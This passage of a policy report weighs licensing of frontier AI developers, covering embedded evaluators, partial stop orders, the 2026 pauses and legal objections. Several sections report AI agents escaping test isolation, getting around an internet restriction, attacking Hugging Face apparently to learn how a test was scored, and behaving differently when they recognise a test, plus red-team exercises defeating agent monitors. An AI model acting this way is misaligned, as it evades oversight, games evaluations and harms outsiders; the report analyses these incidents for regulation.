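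On November 16, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the laboratory's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares four of the arrangements.

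| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged material or model design | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | One narrow subject | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models, periods and staff | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence |
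| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models and selected tests | No results on internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work.

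Access to employees matters as much as access to files, because an employee can point out what an outsider would not think to look for. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would discourage employees from reporting problems in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

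Apollo also needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence before it can publish what employees say. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, although readers may learn only that evidence exists and not what it is.

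Both companies choose their evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but the company under review has a reason to prefer friendly reviewers. In the pathogen programme, the FBI checks people for the laboratory. A government check of evaluators could protect secrets without giving the developer a say in who inspects it.

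Payment arrangements vary. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian report, gives a stricter condition, which Accenture would not meet, that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it.

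Non-profits can raise their own money, and METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. A regulator could also charge all developers a fee and assign the evaluators itself, much as the experimenters in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

Embedded evaluation differs most from a licensing inspection in who receives the findings. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the evaluators will publish what they can, but none of the announced terms requires them to report to a regulator. Embedded evaluators can only persuade the company or alert the public, unlike bank examiners, who work for an authority that can order changes.

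Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The three had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

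A small team can learn more by testing a control directly than by reading everything. In March a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and in October one METR and one Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises exposed new weaknesses. Like GAO's undercover purchases, these tests can show how often a control fails. If the tester plants 50 forbidden actions and the monitor catches 45, an inspector learns that it misses about one in ten, which a count of its ordinary alarms would not reveal.

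### Stopping part of a company's work

A pathogen regulator can close one room and leave the rest of the laboratory open. An AI regulator would also need ways to stop only part of a developer's work, especially if governments and firms relied on the developer's models every day. The table shows what each kind of order would stop.

| Order | What it stops | What can continue | Who feels it first |
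|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Work on the next model | Existing services and internal use | The developer |
| Stop internal use | Staff and agents using the new model | Existing services, and research with older models | The developer's engineers |
| Stop release | Public access to the new model | Existing services, training and internal use | Customers waiting for the model |
| Withdraw a model | Use by existing customers | Training and research | Firms and government offices that rely on it |

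A regulator should choose which kind of order to issue according to where the danger is. Blocking a release would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test. Stopping internal use would have dealt with it but could have slowed repairs, because engineers use AI models to write code. Amodei wrote in a June essay on Anthropic's proposals that these models now write most of the code at major AI companies. However, engineers told to stop using the newest model could use an older one while they fixed the problem.

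Withdrawing a model would be the hardest order for a regulator to give. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, its partners in defensive security work also lost access. Texas A&M and the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory lost months of research when the CDC stopped their work, but a hospital or a bank may need its software every hour. The regulator might therefore hesitate to order a withdrawal, and the developer would know that.

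Planning could reduce this problem. American regulators require the largest banks to explain in advance how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to keep an older, approved model ready to replace a newer one. If the regulator withdrew the newer model, customers would lose some performance but could keep working, which would make the threat of withdrawal more credible.

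### What the pauses of 2026 prove

Developers can halt advanced work, as two did in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20 an agent in training got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

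Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal testing. The outside tests have since resumed, according to Captain Compliance.

These pauses show that a developer can stop selected work without shutting down its services, and restart it later. They are much weaker evidence about an order that a company opposes, because OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to stop, when to stop it and what would be good enough to resume. A company that disagreed with a regulator could define the forbidden work narrowly, move it to another team or go to court. The regulator would then need to see the company's computing records to check that the training had stopped.

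*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could halt together, describes four versions of a pause, from weakest to strongest. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under set conditions. In the third, they pause based on the results of a shared auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. A licence would be close to the fourth version, while the 2026 pauses fit the first.

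The clearest case of compulsion that year was the export-control letter to Anthropic, which the company obeyed within hours. But the letter concerned access to finished models, and outsiders can easily see when a company cuts off customers, while it is much harder for them to check that it has stopped a training run. Anthropic itself thinks the means of slowing down are incomplete. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that when the company endorsed an open letter by AI company employees in July, it wrote that society needed tools to pace AI development deliberately.

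### An accident that no background check would catch

The older regimes focus most on who holds the dangerous thing. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI, a well-known company, was testing its own system, and nobody there had set out to attack the site. METR's August 2026 report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the attack's main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Even a perfect investigation of OpenAI's owners, staff and intentions would not have revealed this danger.

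Anthropic's Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of real organisations, as Tom's Guide describes. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth before safety. No court has yet tested these claims. If they are right, a licensing authority should examine how a company makes decisions as well as how it builds its test environments.

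The closest older parallel is a laboratory accident such as Dugway's shipments of live anthrax. In both cases a legitimate organisation trusted a safety measure that did not work, and the harm reached outsiders. Both organisations were also doing work with a protective purpose. Dugway's spores helped other laboratories test detection equipment, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. If regulators punish every accident in a test, developers may test less and know less about their models.

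But an AI agent can search for a way out of its container, which anthrax cannot do. A more capable agent may find a gap that earlier models missed, so a test environment that held last year's model may not hold this year's. Unlike Dugway's spores, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo and OpenAI found in the research that UA.News describes.

The safety case fits this danger better than a background check because the developer must state the conditions under which its argument holds. A case for one agent working alone would not cover 1,200 agents that can exchange messages. The evidence for a larger group may not exist yet. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that they lacked "good approaches" for understanding what AI agents are doing when many work together, according to Mother Jones. Until such methods exist, a licensing authority could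 approve small groups of agents and refuse large ones.

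## Arguments for and against licensing AI developers

People who study AI policy disagree about whether any authority should be powerful enough to stop a company from running a thousand AI agents together. Supporters of licensing think some AI disasters would be impossible to undo. Opponents raise five main objections: licensing would protect the leading companies, fail to contain the technology, require regulators to judge what they cannot measure, restrict speech, and push AI development abroad.

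### The case for asking first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why punishing an AI developer after harm occurs may not be enough. A model can have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people use it, and its abilities can spread quickly to others. For example, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

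A fine would not get those files back, and no company could pay for the deaths in an epidemic. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) attributes support for licensing to the worry that harm could be severe and that liability would apply only afterward.

Licensing is more practical because there are few developers. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, where producing a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An AI authority would probably make fewer decisions a year than one British police force makes about guns.

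Supporters also argue that a regulator learns more if it can refuse a licence. A developer knows far more about its model than any official, and has little reason to volunteer bad news. In 1960, for example, a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. The company had to keep answering because it could not sell the drug without her approval. By the time doctors abroad identified the danger in late 1961, thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries and far fewer in the United States.

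Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. In 2023, they warned that licensing the models that existed then could be out of proportion to the risk.

The events of 2026 come close to meeting the first half of this condition, at least for hacking. Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The condition concerns potential harm, so it can be met even though neither event killed anyone. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, where no comparable incident has occurred.

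The second half of the condition is harder to judge. In May, ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued that the arrival of Claude Mythos required the government to move beyond voluntary oversight led by developers. California's disclosure law had been in effect for six months when Hugging Face was attacked, but it gave the state no power to prevent the attack. However, no American government has yet tried compulsory testing with outside audits, so nobody can say that this milder approach has failed. For now, the condition supports licensing a few activities, such as releasing a model with exceptional hacking ability, more strongly than it supports licensing every frontier model.

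### Protection for the leading companies

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power "in unsustainable ways". He would rather keep the technology open so that society can use it to defend itself.

Others object on economic grounds. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, points out that large companies can afford the licensing process and can influence the requirements to keep newcomers out. A licence that cost $20 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork would take 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 per cent of a $50 million one. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) predicts that compulsory vetting would do little for security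 and would harm innovation and competition.

The effects of licensing also depend on which activity requires a license. In a follow-up essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguishes releasing a model's files from deploying the model as a service. Big companies such as OpenAI mostly sell access and keep the files, so a rule that covers only the release of files would burden developers who release theirs but not these companies.

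Supporters of licensing reply that a high threshold would exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anderljung's team proposes subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. A shall-issue rule would also help, because officials could not reject a qualified newcomer to please an established company.

These replies answer Reason's objection better than Howard's. A $1 billion threshold would exempt a start-up until it became a serious rival to the leaders, but it would then need a licence that they already had. The threshold would also not reduce the power of the few companies above it. Brookings' *Licensing AI Is Not the Answer but It Contains the Answers* argues that licensing is especially inadequate if it covers only the largest efforts, but a threshold low enough to meet that objection would make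 the problem Howard raises worse.

Research did not become concentrated under the pathogen rules, which is somewhat reassuring, though the surge in funding may have helped. Two measures could show whether licensing has the same result in AI: how many new companies reach the frontier before and after it begins, and whether a first licence takes much longer to obtain than an established company's next one.

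### Whether a licence could contain AI

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more basic objection in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in June 2023. They rejected non-proliferation, under which only licensed organisations could build the most advanced models. They thought governments could not enforce such a rule and that it would benefit only incumbents.

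These two claims can both be true, although an unenforceable rule would seem to protect no one. The rule could bind law-abiding companies but not others, much as a permit requirement that only gun shops check does not stop private sales.

Since 2023 it has become clearer how a government could enforce a licence against the largest developers. There are few of them, and they depend on huge data centres. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two models within hours of receiving a government letter. The claim that licensing is infeasible is therefore too strong for American companies that sell access to models they run on their own computers.

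Howard's objection about surveillance is much stronger for developers who follow the leading ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that better methods and cheaper computing cut the cost of a given AI capability to about a tenth within 12 months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $100 million next year and $1 million in three years. A licence for projects above $100 million would stop covering models like today's best after about a year. Keeping them covered would mean lowering the threshold until it included thousands of small developers, which would require the kind of surveillance Howard fears.

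A frontier licence can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. The delay is worth having if others use it to prepare. Software companies could fix the flaws that a new model finds, and firms that make DNA to order could improve their checks for dangerous sequences.

Researchers can measure the delay in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026. They can record when a model with similar hacking skills becomes free to download and how many important programs have been repaired by then. A gap of a few weeks would support Kapoor and Narayanan, while a gap of a year or more, with most of the repairs done, would be good evidence for controlling access.

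### What regulators can measure

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, had already examined this comparison with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?*. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a product must undergo a minimum of experiments and the government bases its licence at least partly on them.

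They find that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly in several ways. One is that the product is hard to define. A pill sold ten years after its trial should be the same as the pill in the trial, whereas Ball reports that AI developers update their models almost weekly. Another is that the risks are much more uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how often a known side effect occurs, but nobody has a full list of the harms to look for in AI, let alone their probabilities.

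Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) adds that applying a term such as "dangerous capabilities" in practice involves value judgements and is sometimes technically infeasible. It also warns that a single AI "super-regulator" would overlap with the many agencies that already oversee uses of AI.

Even supporters of vetting think the government has too few resources for it. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) argues for mandatory vetting before release, but says that the $15 million budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, is too small for it to assess models systematically. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* questions whether CAISI's evaluations are independent of industry, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's deep cuts to federal agencies undermine trust in its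 oversight. Ball notes that Congress has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties support the controls.

A regulator would find money easier to obtain than expertise. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on AI over three years. A 1 per cent fee on that spending would raise about $167 million a year, 11 times CAISI's budget. Expertise would still be scarce, and officials who lack it tend to defer to the companies they regulate. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry.

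Another proposal is to license private assessors, which can pay higher salaries than a government agency and so recruit staff more easily. But they are no better able than officials to measure an unknown danger. Stanford HAI would instead start with incident reports and outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials learn about the risks and check companies' claims without a large new agency.

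A government that requires disclosure could later add the power to refuse permission, one danger at a time, as tests for each become reliable. Hacking is the obvious first candidate, because the June 2026 executive order already directs agencies to build a test for it. Just Security regards that test as part of the groundwork for a compulsory system.

Researchers could test whether assessors are ready to inform licensing decisions by planting known flaws in a model and giving copies to several teams without telling them what to look for. If the teams found most of the flaws and agreed on how serious they were, a regulator could reasonably refuse licences based on such assessments. If they disagreed widely, a developer's licence would depend on which team happened to assess its model.

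### The First Amendment

A licence requires permission in advance. American courts view this requirement with suspicion when the activity is speech, and they call a rule that stops speech before it happens a prior restraint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) is the most detailed study of how this applies to AI.

The closest precedent concerned the export licence that the US government required for encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, sued for the right to publish it. A district court ruled for him, and a Ninth Circuit panel did the same in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel's ruling did not extend to object code, the version written for machines. The decision is not binding today because the court withdrew it for a rehearing that never took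 place.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which people cannot read. They expect courts to treat a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points.

If the First Amendment does apply, the government's task will depend on what it restricts. The table summarises Mark and Scher's analysis.

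| Rule | Likely treatment | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing certain AI research | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Licence that tests what a model writes, such as instructions for a biological weapon | Restriction based on content | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| Licence that tests how a model behaves, such as scheming against its developer | Restriction that is neutral about content | An important interest and a rule substantially related to it |

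The Supreme Court applied the strictest of these standards in 1971, when it let The New York Times publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The standard for restrictions based on content is easier for the government to meet. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the court upheld a ban on giving training and advice to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court could accept a similar argument about AI that helps people make biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control over AI too speculative.

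A licence that restricts speech must usually have four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. That requirement seems to conflict with safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. A law could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to submit its evidence first and the government to defend any refusal before a judge.

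These safeguards are a reason to prefer shall-issue licences. Courts object most to laws that give officials unlimited discretion over permits, so the Sanders–Casar bill looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than a licence with published tests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that the government would use an "FDA for AI" to punish companies it dislikes, and sees a particular risk of retaliation when the product can create expressive content. Published tests would make such retaliation harder to hide, but officials could still choose tests that a company they disliked would probably fail.

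Compulsory tests might also affect speech indirectly, because developers change a model's training to pass them. Mark and Scher cite research suggesting that safety training can strengthen a model's political biases. A regulator could check for this by comparing a model's answers to political questions before and after the training changes.

Mark and Scher regard administrative law as a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech. Congress would have to pass a statute, because courts expect clear authority for major new powers. Ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. On a Lawfare podcast in May 2026, Dean Ball also discussed the government's lack of clear authority to require vetting.

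A Supreme Court ruling on whether model weights or AI-written text count as speech would settle much of the legal question. Cato fears that officials would treat similar models differently because of the views in their output or who made them. A public record of license refusals, with reasons, would show whether this was happening.

### Moving the work abroad

President Trump dropped the May draft of his AI order partly because he feared losing ground to China. That fear is reasonable, but how much a licence slows American companies depends on what it covers.

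Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of their foreign rivals, and each new generation of models takes four months to build. If a licence delays every release by a month but lets development continue in the meantime, the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. If developers must instead wait a month before starting each new generation, they lose a month every time, and the lead disappears after seven generations, or just under three years. This assumes that rivals keep their current pace, but those that learn by copying American models would slow down too.

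A company could avoid the wait for a licence by moving its training to another country. Supporters of licensing reply that it would still want American customers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a regulator could shut serious offenders out of the market. A law could also apply the same tests to any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. In the system Smith proposes, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre and OpenAI would need another to train a model there. This would make moving harder still, because a start-up can relocate much faster than anyone can replace a large data centre.

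Access to the American market matters less to a developer that gives its models away, or to a government that wants its own AI regardless of what Americans buy. Ball cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as partial evidence that even controls on advanced chips will not stop China from building frontier AI.

The remaining reply is an agreement between countries. Ball wrote in 2025 that there was no path to global governance of AI, though he thought a working American system would put the country in a better position if an opportunity arose. A smaller group of allied countries could start by accepting each other's AI licences, using the same test that the NRC applies to Agreement States. Developers would not have to repeat the process in each member country, but the arrangement would not bind China unless China joined.

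Europe provides an early test of the market-access argument, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The argument gains support if developers comply to keep European customers, while the objection gains support if they withhold their best models from Europe or move training to countries with weaker rules.

### Alternatives to a licence

Some critics of licensing want other controls on AI developers. Under one alternative, which the FRONTIER Act includes, companies write their own safety frameworks and outsiders audit them. Supporters like this because a company knows its own systems best and can change a framework faster than Congress can change a law. Anderljung's team agrees that voluntary standards can help build the expertise that regulation later needs, but thinks they are unlikely to be enough alone.

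Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation more on the whole company than on individual models. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations. A rule for large developers would have covered it. Such a rule would also address dangers that testing a model cannot reveal, such as careless protection of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

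Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law covering only models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. Covering the company avoids this problem but could miss a small team that builds a powerful model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, so their approach could include a company licence as well as lighter duties.

In his paper on private governance, Ball proposes voluntary certification. A government commission would license several private regulators, and a developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified model could not sue the developer for damages, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to electricity, since nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes its customers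 commit with a computer. He thinks competing regulators would find better and cheaper methods than a single agency.

Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection. The protection would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, so the victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still sue.

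This plan gives developers an incentive to join, but they would still choose who checks them. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, who were too lenient. A developer that expected to fail the checks could stay out and risk being sued. The plan also removes part of the liability that Shavell recommends keeping alongside regulation.

Supporters of a ban with no permits argue that nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people. If they are right, no applicant could honestly meet a safety standard, and a permit office would only create pressure to approve something anyway. A ban would also spare officials from comparing safety arguments they may not understand.

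A ban would be harder to defend in court than licensing. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment covers AI, an outright prohibition on development would come close to a classic prior restraint. The argument for a ban would weaken if a developer produced a safety case for a highly capable model and hostile experts could not refute it, and would grow stronger if developers repeatedly failed to produce one.
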